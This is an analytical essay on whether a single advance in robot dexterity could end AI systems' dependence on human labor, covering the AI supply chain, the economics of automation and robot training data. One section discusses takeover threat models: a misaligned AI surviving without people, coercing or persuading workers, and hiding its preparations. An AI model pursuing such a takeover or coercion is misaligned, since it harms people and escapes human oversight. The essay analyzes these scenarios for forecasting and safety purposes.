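# Would one advance in robot dexterity end AI's dependence on human labor all at once?

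## Why AI systems still need human hands, and the argument in outline

AI systems run on physical machines that wear out. Large models run on specialized chips in data centers, which have their own power and cooling equipment. The chips come from factories at the end of a long supply chain, and the electricity comes from a grid of power stations and lines. People still do much of the work of building, running and repairing all of this.

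Economists want to know when machines could take that work over, because the timing affects how fast output can grow. Researchers who study the risks of AI want to know too, because a system that cannot keep its own hardware running needs living people to do it. The change could come gradually, with machines taking one job after another over many decades. It could also come abruptly if much of the remaining human work requires the same missing capability, skilled handling of objects in unpredictable places, because one advance in robotics could then remove many bottlenecks together.

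### The jobs along the chain

One end of the chain is around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Two companies produced high-purity quartz there in 2025, according to *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (Goodin, 2026). They mine a rock that also contains feldspar and mica, crush, wash, scrub and sort it, and process the quartz physically, chemically and thermally. At least one of them then ships its product overseas for further processing. Photographs on the website of The Quartz Corp, a producer, show one worker at a microscope and another at a packing station beside a large bag of the finished sand.

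The American Ceramic Society explains that manufacturers melt silicon in a crucible made of this quartz, then lower in a seed crystal to grow an ingot, which they slice into wafers. The quartz itself does not end up in the chips. Goodin finds no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most of its uses.

Robots and other automated machines already do much of the work in chip plants, but technicians still load wafers into the equipment that forms the circuits, set and adjust its controls, repair it during production and test the finished chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Semiconductor Processing Technicians* reports 31,900 of these technicians in 2024, with one month to a year of on-the-job training. The US figure is a poor guide to the world total, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips.

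Power stations need people as well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, the United States had 43,700 such jobs in 2025. Operators start and stop turbines and generators, read gauges, and leave the control room to check equipment on foot. Dispatchers write the switching orders that steer current around a line under repair. Line workers do the repairs. According to O*NET's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, an entry in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, their tasks include climbing poles, replacing or straightening damaged ones, stringing cable, trimming trees, and splicing and soldering conductors.

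At the data center, monitoring software detects a failure and alerts the staff. The staff then have to be on site, because nobody can otherwise confirm what has happened, as *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) describes the traditional arrangement. (The paper proposes robots for part of this work.)

Other jobs are done far from any computer. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine, is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They disagree sharply about when AI will stop needing human labor, but they agree that it now needs a great deal, and Cotra guesses that it depends on tens of millions of people. Lee's examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic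 cable, and crawling under buildings to connect it. He points out that if the supply chain needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, and the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. She offered this definition to replace arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, which she thought had become arguments about words. She thinks AI is more likely than not to reach self-sufficiency within ten years.

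The definition covers two kinds of work, upkeep and growth. For upkeep, robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power equipment, the buildings and the chips. For growth, the AI systems could multiply for a while by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ended, they would have to mine more quartz, make more chips and build more power stations, and over the long run find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out.

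Capability alone does not meet the definition. Suppose an AI system could in principle run every power station on Earth, but people still run them all. If those people died, the grid might fail before the system could build and place enough robots. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition because it makes forecasters consider deployment as well as what AI can do in a test. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can say how replaceable the last human workers are.

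Self-sufficiency matters for safety because it would let a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, survive without them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a conflict in which everybody on Earth falls dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, replies that the AI would lose too. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, last about five to seven years, and parts of the power grid break all the time. Much of the knowledge of how to make replacements is held by particular engineers, who passed it on by apprenticeship, so an AI that killed them would destroy its own support.

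AI Impacts grants that such an AI might work out how to do everything itself, but argues that it could not be confident without practice, and people would notice practice at making semiconductors or running a grid much more easily than a hidden motive. The AI might instead enslave or persuade the workers it needs, but it would have to do this to a very large and scattered group. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which its own survival would serve. An AI indifferent to its future would have no such reason for restraint, though it would also have less reason to seize power. One reader objected that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's position and so overlooks partial workarounds. That seems a fair complaint about how long AI's dependence on people would protect them, but it does not remove the protection.

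AI's dependence on human labor protects better against extinction than against other harms. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it is doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still manipulating or coercing people into doing key physical tasks. The funder Coefficient Giving cites her for a stronger claim than her post makes, that no takeover could last without self-sufficiency. Both agree that AI systems are currently "bottlenecked by their need for human hands", in Coefficient Giving's phrase.

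### The weakest link

It is tempting to read "machines do 99 percent of the work" as "machines are 99 percent of the way to independence". Economists have a model that shows why this is wrong. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. With $Y_i$ for the amount of task $i$ that gets done, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1.$$

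The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task, called the weakest link, however abundant the others are.

With σ = ½, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, with one term per task. Suppose a data center needs 100 essential tasks. Machines do 99 of them in practically unlimited quantities, so each of those adds almost nothing to the sum. People do the last task, splicing failed power cables. If they splice enough for ten units of output, the data center produces ten units, and making the other 99 tasks a thousand times cheaper or faster changes almost nothing. If the people disappear, the last term becomes infinite and output falls to zero, though a real data center would keep running until enough cables had failed.

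Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same idea to explain why vast increases in the number of transistors in computers have not made people proportionally more productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. In his setting people are still at work, and the weak links slow growth. Self-sufficiency is a stricter test because it removes people entirely, so one task that machines can't do is enough to fail it.

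### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines could perform every task and still do many of them badly. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three stages by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans left it.

**Adequacy** is the first point at which output would not fall to zero without people. No major sector has reached it, on her account. Farmers have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but these would stand still without the farmers. **Parity** comes when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people, though people may still be better at many subtasks. **Supremacy** comes when output would rise if the people left, because working with them reduces output by more than they contribute. This is already true in chess, where a human partner only slows a strong program down.

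Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole supply chain of chips, chip plants, equipment makers and power stations. The "end of dependence" here refers to adequacy in AI production. Cotra does not explicitly equate adequacy with self-sufficiency, and says only that supremacy in production lies well past barely self-sufficient AI, but the definitions fit closely. Self-sufficiency requires slightly more, because a production chain that ran without people but wore out faster than it could replace itself would count as adequate for a while and still eventually fail. The threshold is therefore adequacy that at least keeps up with wear. That is far below the point at which robots do everything better than people, and an economy could reach it while employers still preferred human workers for many jobs.

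### Hands, places and Moravec's paradox

Dexterous manipulation is the controlled handling of objects with hands or grippers, including grasping a part, fitting it, turning it, and adjusting force along the way. To splice a cable, for example, a line worker cuts and peels the sheathing, cleans the conductors, twists the ends together or joins them with metal clamps, and solders the joint. Lee stresses how well the human hand suits such work, with its dense sense of touch, its precision and its many degrees of freedom (the separate ways its joints can move). Applying the right force is often the hard part. A robot has to grip an object firmly enough to hold it and gently enough not to crush it.

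An unstructured setting is a place that nobody has arranged for a machine, where the objects, light, access and events vary. A chip plant's cleanroom, with its filtered air and assigned stations, is close to the opposite. Line workers' settings are far less structured. In O\*NET's survey, all of them reported working outdoors in all weather every day. At least once a week, 91 percent faced glaring or inadequate light and 69 percent worked in cramped or awkward positions. Structure is a matter of degree, and people frequently supply it. Lee describes a common arrangement in which a robot bolted to the floor does 90 percent of a task and a person sets the box of parts where the robot can reach it.

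Moravec's paradox is the observation that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in the 1980s that it was far easier to give a computer an adult's skill at checkers than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution had refined sight and movement over a very long time, which makes them feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. The paradox also applies among physical tasks. Lee notes that dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots, while picking up a fragile object is easy for people but hard for robots. In slides for a talk in January 2026, Jones and Tonetti mention Moravec beside their assumption that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, ones at which human labor is unproductive. If that is right, the work that remains for people is disproportionately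 work that people do well.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that dependence could end abruptly needs each of these steps:

1. AI systems are self-sufficient only when machines cover every essential task in keeping them running and multiplying.
2. Most of the essential tasks that people still do require dexterous manipulation in unstructured settings.
3. That dexterity is one capability, or follows from one, so that a robot able to do some of these tasks could soon do nearly all of them.
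4. The capability arrives within a short time, with no long stretch of partial success.
5. Companies deploy the robots faster than people can respond, whether by regulating them or by deliberately keeping human workers in essential jobs.

By definition, every essential task must be covered, because the process stops without it. A task can be covered without imitating the person who did it. Lee suggests that people might redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robot hands. A redesign that made a task unnecessary would remove the need to cover it.

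The dispute concerns the other four premises, any of which could be false on its own. Dexterity might be a single capability but improve so slowly that its effects spread over thirty years. A robot might acquire it suddenly, but factories might then need a decade to build enough copies. Or the robots might arrive quickly and in large numbers, but some of the remaining tasks might depend on something other than dexterity.

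## The case that one advance would remove many bottlenecks together

Some people expect tasks as different as splicing a power line, packing quartz and repairing a chip-making machine to be automated at about the same time, because they think automating them all depends on one capability. They disagree about what that capability is. The **training argument** holds that a robot model trained on enough varied physical work would become good at most of it at about the same time. The **intelligence argument** holds that an AI able to do any job a person can do from a desk could also learn to run a robot, so capable robots would follow soon after general AI.

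Cotra has used both arguments, and makes the training argument in her conversation with Lee. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the intelligence argument in more detail. Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, where Cotra used to lead grantmaking on technical AI safety, so their views are not quite independent.

### Broad training and broad skill

Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, could see why a company would train an AI on one very specific step in chipmaking. But the supply chain has thousands of parts farther upstream, and she asked how AI would take over the less rewarding ones. Cotra guessed that general-purpose robots would do much of that work, and compared physical work with what had already happened to mental work.

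Programmers automated the easier mental tasks separately, by writing down the rules of arithmetic and building special programs for chess and certain kinds of search. But the harder tasks of coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions came within reach of machines "all in a mush around the same time", because developers trained models on a very broad range of material.

Language models could gain such different skills together because of how they learn. During its main training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. That text includes computer programs, arguments, letters and history books, so anything that improves prediction in general, such as a larger network or more text, tends to improve all of these skills without a separate project for each.

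Cotra thinks physical work is partway along the same path. Machines took over some physical tasks in the 1700s and 1800s and others in the 1950s, with separate equipment for each task. Self-driving cars are more general than last century's factory robots because they can handle many kinds of streets, but they can only drive, and they often include special-purpose parts such as route planners. The next step would be a generalist robot model, a single neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements and is trained on many tasks, often with many robot bodies. If the analogy holds, such a model would learn to dig, wire and bolt from the same training, as a language model learned to write both essays and code.

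Robotics companies are already betting on part of this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, finds that most of the manipulation results it reviewed come from systems trained broadly first and then adapted to particular tasks. Some companies start from models of images and text, some from video generators, and others from huge simulations or recordings of real robots, but all expect broad training to produce better robots than training from scratch on each task. They could be right even if robots become usable for different tasks at different times. A broadly trained model might beat a specialist at both folding shirts and soldering, yet become usable for folding shirts ten years before it is usable for soldering.

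Cotra's argument also depends on software being the main obstacle. As she understands it, manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and these robots are not very useful. She leans toward blaming their software rather than their hardware, as she does for self-driving cars, but says she would want to learn more about touch and the physical limits of robots. If she is right, one better model could improve many existing machines at once, but more training will not fix the problem if it lies in the robots' hands.

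Even very broad training would leave gaps, because machines running the whole chain alone would meet jobs that nobody had recorded. Cotra expects companies to train robots directly on the valuable tasks that hold up chip production, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a reward signal. For everything else, she expects robots that can read the manual, "do it badly at first, then figure it out by trial and error". This is a more modest claim than saying that robots would master every trade. A robot that repairs pumps slowly and wastes parts might still be good enough if it fixed them faster than they wore out.

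However, mistakes made during trial and error do much more damage in some tasks than in others. A robot learning to sort bolts can drop a thousand of them without much harm, but one learning to work on a high-voltage line may destroy the line, which may also power the computers running the robot's own model. To learn tasks where mistakes do serious damage, robots would need good simulators, spare equipment to practice on, or skills carried over from safer work.

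The history of language models also fits "most tasks at about the same time" better than "all tasks at about the same time". In her January post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the best AI systems could not yet run a profitable vending machine. She thought they still lagged people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, even though they beat human experts on short tasks. A few such gaps matter a great deal under the weakest-link model, though they would not for most purposes. Cotra's argument also relies on AI learning on the job to do unfamiliar physical work.

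Cotra gives a ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI but thinks it could come within five. On the ten-year forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI systems could probably carry on for centuries. She bases this on companies automating software work and physical work in parallel, and on large gains in general AI ability. She also includes a route that needs few dexterous robots, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can push the probability of that route very low. For those who think it is fantasy, as many would, her ten-year figure is too high for robots alone.

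### From desk work to robots

Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, so that somebody could hand it a task as they would to a skilled employee. He says that current systems are not close, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. He claims that if an AI becomes able to do every remote job, it will also be able to operate a robot.

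Remote jobs already require most of the abilities a robot operator needs. Mechanical engineering and animation are two examples. An engineer designing a pump has to picture how the parts fit and whether a wrench can reach the bolts, so an AI that does this job needs spatial reasoning. An animator has to know how a coat swings when its wearer stops walking, which takes physical prediction. Binder adds two more abilities to the list, real-time control and continual learning, which means acquiring skills while working. He argues that a system with all four has what it needs to control a machine. Elsewhere, he has compared such a system to a person who sits down at unfamiliar controls and becomes passable within hours and proficient within months.

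A gripper has to respond within a fraction of a second when a glass starts to slip, and the largest models are too slow to do this. Developers therefore pair a large model, which interprets the scene and chooses the next action, with a fast controller that moves the motors. Binder points to progress on both. Language models can already give high-level direction to robot arms and drones. Training on recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, has produced systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He has also argued that the delicate part of most handling lasts only a second or two, so a fleet of robots or a simulator could attempt it a vast number of times.

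The strength of the argument depends on what counts as a remote job. People fly drones, direct air traffic and operate underwater machines from a distance. If these jobs are included, an AI that can do all remote work can control machines by definition, and the argument is nearly conclusive. But AGI is then harder to reach, and may arrive later than forecasters who think about programming and paperwork expect. If these jobs are left out, AGI may come sooner, but the argument then requires evidence that skill at engineering and animation carries over to controlling a robot arm. Binder thinks an AI that could do one but not the other is logically possible but unlikely. That is a judgment about how AI will develop, and the record so far is mixed. His article opens with AI systems that produce original proofs on long-standing problems in mathematics, while its examples of autonomous dexterity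 are laundry and boxes, as Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect.

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but can't easily write down, is also a challenge for the intelligence argument. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He points to the thousands of people in Taiwan who know things such as which settings prevent which problem on a particular machine.

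Binder answers that tacit knowledge is not limited to manual trades. Office work is full of it, so an AI able to do all remote work must already be good at acquiring it. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI systems on what the Taiwanese workers know, so the systems would have much of that knowledge before anybody disappeared. She also argues that a sufficiently general AI could rediscover the rest by experiment. Her first reply seems stronger while the workers are still there to learn from. In Lee's scenario, her case would have to rest entirely on the second, and nobody knows how many wafers the experiments would ruin.

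AI has an advantage over people because its skills can be copied quickly. An apprentice needs years to learn a machine, even from an experienced technician, but a company can install a trained network on every compatible robot it owns in an afternoon. Binder expects many copies of an AI to learn in parallel, if that proves feasible, and firms to specialize the result and duplicate it as often as they like. This would automate a given task everywhere at nearly the same time. Automating different tasks together also requires a general model, because copying a robot that can splice cable only produces more robots that can splice cable.

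Cotra moved close to this position in her later post for Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI systems to take over AI research first, and thinks the resulting systems could learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's need. Those skills would include mining, electrical engineering, semiconductor manufacturing and operating robots. The main remaining work would be deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to control.

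The newsletter Second Thoughts made an older, looser form of the argument. Its writer supposed that highly capable robots would follow "within a few years at most" once AI could handle most knowledge work. Asked to defend this, the writer cited recent progress in robot software, the help AI could give robotics research, and the heavy investment that would come once the goal looked close, but conceded that this was "all handwaving". Binder's version is better because it names the skills that would carry over, but nobody can test it directly until an AI can do all remote work.

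### What would fall together, when, and with how much warning

If the training argument is right, the tasks robots are most likely to master together are those that resemble what they have practiced. Handling objects on a bench would come early because companies can record it cheaply. Crawling under a building to connect a cable would come later, unless robots could by then learn it on the spot. The timing would depend on how quickly companies gathered varied physical data and how well models used it.

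The intelligence argument implies that a wider group of bottlenecks would disappear together. An AI that could do all remote work would take over planning, record-keeping and fault diagnosis in a power station, as well as turning its valves. People would be left with the tasks, in any trade, that no available machine could physically reach or do. The timing would depend on progress in general AI, and then on how long it took to build the machines. Dexterity would be one of many results of that progress, so a breakthrough in dexterity would not be the event to wait for.

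If people must still do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. By then somebody would probably have automated the last task too. This is a good answer to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would stop growth, but it doesn't show that AI would stop needing people, since all of that output would still require human work. At his estimate of roughly one doubling a year for a fully automated economy, 20-fold growth would take a little over four years, and longer from a slow start. The economy could therefore grow enormously for several years while a strike by the remaining workers could still halt all production.

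Cotra expects a shorter gap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. Such systems could at first use human labor to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two they might control enough machinery to run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also puts software before physical production, but expects the physical part to take longer. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

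The two arguments also call for watching different things. Under the training argument, progress in robotics itself would give warning. Cotra would look for several signs, including improvement in robot hands, how fast manufacturers build humanoids, and how well general-purpose robot models cope when their surroundings change. If robot software stagnated for two or three years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. She would also like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and estimate how many people could die tomorrow without affecting the AI systems. If she is right, the number of people AI depends on, which she guesses is now tens of millions, should fall.

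If the intelligence argument is right, robots could look mediocre until quite late, so any warning would have to come from AI's progress at desk work. Cotra worries that a company with a large lead might keep its best systems for internal use and sell weaker ones, which would hide some of that progress. She wants developers to publish their highest internal test scores at regular intervals, such as every three months, and researchers to track how far AI has spread through chip design, chip manufacturing and the making of chip equipment. Even with this information, she expects an ambiguous period rather than a clear moment.

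### Who would pay for the automation

Both arguments depend on financial incentives. Once AI could handle every part of its own production, Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate because it would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, since the industry is not heavily regulated and adopts new technology readily. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could buy its way into that part of the supply chain.

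Lee is less sure that the chip plants would gain much. The owner would save the salaries of thousands of workers, but the plant might not run much faster without them, because machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more plants. She says AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and Collier adds that efforts to build plants in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he is unsure whether they lack manual labor or the experience of Taiwanese engineers, which robot dexterity alone would not replace.

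Binder calculates that a robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself after doing 1,000 hours of the worker's job. That would take six weeks if the robot ran around the clock, and only about six months on a 40-hour week. The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and computing, and it assumes that the robot works as fast as the person. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed and needed a technician every week would be a much worse purchase. But if the assumptions held, most factory owners would want the robots, and Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

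Profit is a good explanation for why somebody would automate a large, expensive job, but a much weaker one for why small jobs would be automated at the same time. A robot maker wouldn't spend years developing a machine just for the quartz packing stations of Spruce Pine, but it would sell the quartz companies a general-purpose robot it had already developed for warehouses. So robot makers have an incentive to serve the obscure parts of the supply chain only if robot skill is general, and that incentive can't be used as evidence that it is.

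### The missing data

The comparison with language models is weakest on training data. Developers trained language models mostly on books, code and arguments that people had spent decades putting on the internet for other reasons. There was no comparable record of the movements and forces involved in ordinary manual work.

Robots have far less training data than language models. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that the company Physical Intelligence took a year to collect about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, its first general robot model. That is about five years of full-time work for one person. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortfall the "robot data gap", and by a naive estimate, closing it would take tens to hundreds of thousands of years. *HumanScale* (2026) puts all the world's public robot data at only about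 20,000 hours, even on a generous count. Collecting more by teleoperation requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator for the whole session, a staged scene and constant maintenance. Even a cheap station costs around $20,000.

Those who expect rapid progress reply that robots could collect the data as they work. If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year and recorded everything, they would add 20 million hours a year, a thousand times the present public supply. But customers will not buy 10,000 robots that can't yet do anything useful, and a working robot mostly records the tasks it already does well. A company with enough money could pay people to operate the robots until they can do useful work on their own.

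Simulation avoids the cost of hardware, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots in parallel, often faster than real time. Simulators still model contact and soft materials poorly, which is a serious weakness for work on dexterity. But improving them takes physics and programming, and AI could help with that well before it could do every remote job.

The most promising reply at present uses video of people. An hour of footage from someone wearing a camera at work costs very little, and it shows human hands doing the tasks that robots need to learn. The largest collection that *HumanScale* describes has a million hours of human activity, 50 times the public supply of robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on first-person video with tracked hand movements and found that more video steadily improved its performance on robots with many-jointed hands. *HumanScale* found that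 human video could work better than an equal amount of robot data in the first stage of training.

This weakens the data objection considerably, but video doesn't record how hard a hand is squeezing. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that people and robots move differently, which can limit what carries over to robots even when the hand tracking is accurate. Robot data are also still necessary. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a system called DexWild that learned from people working in 93 places and then succeeded 68.5 percent of the time in places it had never seen, nearly four times the rate from robot data alone. Its performance fell, however, when the share of human data grew too large.

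*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that *EgoScale*'s prediction error fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video, over more than 20,000 hours, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by the same amount. Going from 20,000 hours to a million would take between five and six doublings, each requiring twice as much new video as the one before. This is steady progress that needs more and more data. Robots could still become useful for many tasks suddenly, if a small drop in error made them good enough at all of those tasks at once, but the curve alone gives no reason to expect that.

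Cotra's later view suggests a different reply, that future AI will need less data. If a new system learned as much from one hour as today's learn from a hundred, the existing 20,000 hours of robot data would be equivalent to two million hours today. People are some evidence that this is possible, since they can learn an unfamiliar manual task in an afternoon, though they have already had years of practice using their bodies. Nobody has yet built a robot model that learns so quickly. This reply also gives up the training argument for the intelligence argument, and relies on AI research rather than robotics to produce the decisive advance.

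## The case that the remaining tasks will fall one by one

Lee expects machines to take over the remaining physical work piece by piece, with people still doing some of it for decades. When he and Cotra compared forecasts, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving. His median was 50 years, compared with Cotra's ten. He found it hard to put numbers on this and relied on intuition from his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which have spread more slowly than he expected.

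### A person for the last one percent

The jobs Lee lists, in mines, forests and crawl spaces and up telephone poles, have little in common and are far apart. If a robot does 99 percent of the work at a mine, a worker at a chip plant in Taiwan can't do the rest. Cotra asked whether millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with only thousands of people doing the leftover jobs. Lee expected it would take far more people, because a modern economy has so many products with so many inputs, though he wasn't sure whether the number would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

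Cotra pointed out that if AI systems needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. Lee did accept a weaker milestone, in which an AI could in principle run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

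Lee also argues that companies would stop short of full automation. A humanoid robot that could do a whole job has to compete with a simpler machine that does most of it, costs less and is easier to repair. So a company buys the simpler machine and hires somebody for the rest of the work, such as unloading a self-driving truck. It then expands by adding more machines and more people. Firms could therefore automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs without fully automating any of them. Going further would also save little. If one worker can do the last percent of 100 jobs, replacing that worker saves one salary, compared with the 99 that the earlier machines saved.

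Factories already automate some tasks while relying on people for others. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel et al., 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usual ratio at 12 to 20 industrial robots for each human technician. It also mentions a plant in Japan where, according to the robot maker FANUC, robots build another robot every 80 seconds. Even in such "dark factories", which need no lights because nobody normally works there, the robots schedule downtime so that a person can come in and make repairs.

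Partial automation can also increase the demand for people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones recalled that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall because AI could do the entire job. Some people who expect very fast AI progress accept this argument too. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that if machines do 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent.

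Lee's 10 or 20 percent chance of "never" comes from a different worry, that human bodies may have advantages steel and plastic cannot match. Airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Bodies also heal, unlike worn motors. But Lee thinks a sufficiently capable AI would probably get around the problem, though it might need a different technology that took decades to develop.

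### Know-how on the night shift

Lee's point about the unwritten knowledge of Taiwan's chip workers is partly about the order in which tasks are automated. Routine tasks already have been, so people mostly do work such as repairing a machine that fails at night, which takes someone who knows that machine and is willing to work the night shift. If so, a robot that could turn any screw would still have to learn which screw to turn, separately for each kind of machine.

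Cotra's two answers, that companies would train AI on this knowledge and that a general enough AI could rediscover it, imply different timing. If companies trained AI on one valuable task after another, they would automate the plants gradually, much as Lee expects. Only an AI that quickly learned to use unfamiliar machines by itself would remove many of these bottlenecks at once. Experiments in a working plant are also expensive. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that stopping one costs about $50 million a day.

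Lee conceded that by the time robots were good enough, companies might have automated so much that some AI already had the information the others needed. He also said he did not know the semiconductor industry well enough to have a strong view. The exchange therefore does not settle how much of the know-how companies will have recorded before they need it.

### Robot abilities in levels

Knuhtsen and colleagues, who are much more optimistic than Lee, describe the robots rather than the whole economy. They call general-purpose robots that can do any task inevitable, but expect them to acquire abilities in stages, each of which makes new kinds of work commercially viable. They define the stages by what customers can profitably use, so a successful laboratory demonstration does not count as reaching one.

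| Level | What the robot can do | Where it stood in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Scripted motion | Repeat programmed movements in a fixed setting | Standard in car and electronics factories |
| 1. Intelligent pick and place | Recognize and grasp items in varying positions | In use for sorting parcels |
| 2. Autonomous mobility | Plan a route and cross varied ground | Early use inspecting construction sites and refineries |
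| 3. Low-skill manipulation | Handle objects in simple tasks that forgive mistakes | Pilots in kitchens, laundries, factories and warehouses |
| 4. Force-dependent tasks | Do delicate work that requires a sense of force and weight | Research |

The account of Level 1 is the best evidence here that tasks will be automated one by one. Between 2015 and 2022, several companies tried to sell robots that picked items from one place and put them in another. An early robot grasped objects 80 percent of the time after 700 hours of practice. Companies eventually reached 99 percent, but getting from there to 99.99 percent was almost as hard, and even that did not always make the robots profitable.

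Whether the robots saved money depended on small differences between tasks. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that ten robots sorting parcels could do the work of 23 people, and that each pick became cheaper than a person's after just over a year. With the mixed goods of an online store, 11 robots did the work of nine people and took three and a half years to become cheaper per pick. Parcels are fairly uniform, so a robot that drops one can usually try again, but in a bin of assorted products it keeps encountering new items. Amazon excluded a quarter of its catalog from robot picking.

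These two tasks were nearly the same, yet one became worth automating well before the other. If that happens with boxes and bottles, it seems likely to happen with power lines and quartz. But these robots predate the generalist models on which Cotra's training argument depends. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the early failures largely on too little data and immature AI, and report that newer models have since fixed many of them. The history of how specialized robots spread may therefore be a poor guide to how general ones will.

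Level 4, which includes plumbing, electrical work and fine assembly, complicates the graded view because Knuhtsen and colleagues think that robots capable of these tasks could automate most of the physical labor market. They describe the whole process as "a steady, deliberate climb", but by their account the last step is by far the largest, and it seems to include much of the maintenance that AI depends on. They don't claim that one discovery would complete the step. Some roboticists think that more visual data will be enough, others think that robots need touch sensors, and the report suggests that different tasks may need different models.

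### Machines against wages

Economists also expect a sequence because a company automates a task only when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, which happens at different times for different tasks. *AI and Scale* (2026) studies computer vision, where a firm has to pay to train a system before using it, so automation pays first where many people do the same task. The paper attributes about 63 percent of the variation in AI's cost advantage across tasks to scale. It projects that by 2035 such systems will have reached 23 percent of firms, which employ 60 percent of workers. A robot model that needed no separate training for each task would weaken this effect.

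Jones and Tonetti build the weak-link formula into a model of the whole economy. In each task, a firm uses either a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. In US private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, so they gradually become the cheaper choice in more tasks, starting with those where they had the greatest relative advantage at the outset.

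Suppose, as a made-up example, that a machine costs twice as much as a worker for welding a car frame and 16 times as much for splicing a cable in a flooded manhole, and that it improves at both jobs 3.6 percent a year faster than the worker. If wages and machine prices stay the same, the machine becomes cheaper at welding after about 20 years and at splicing after nearly 80. The gap comes entirely from the difference in starting costs. In the full model, wages rise relative to the cost of machines, which makes both dates earlier.

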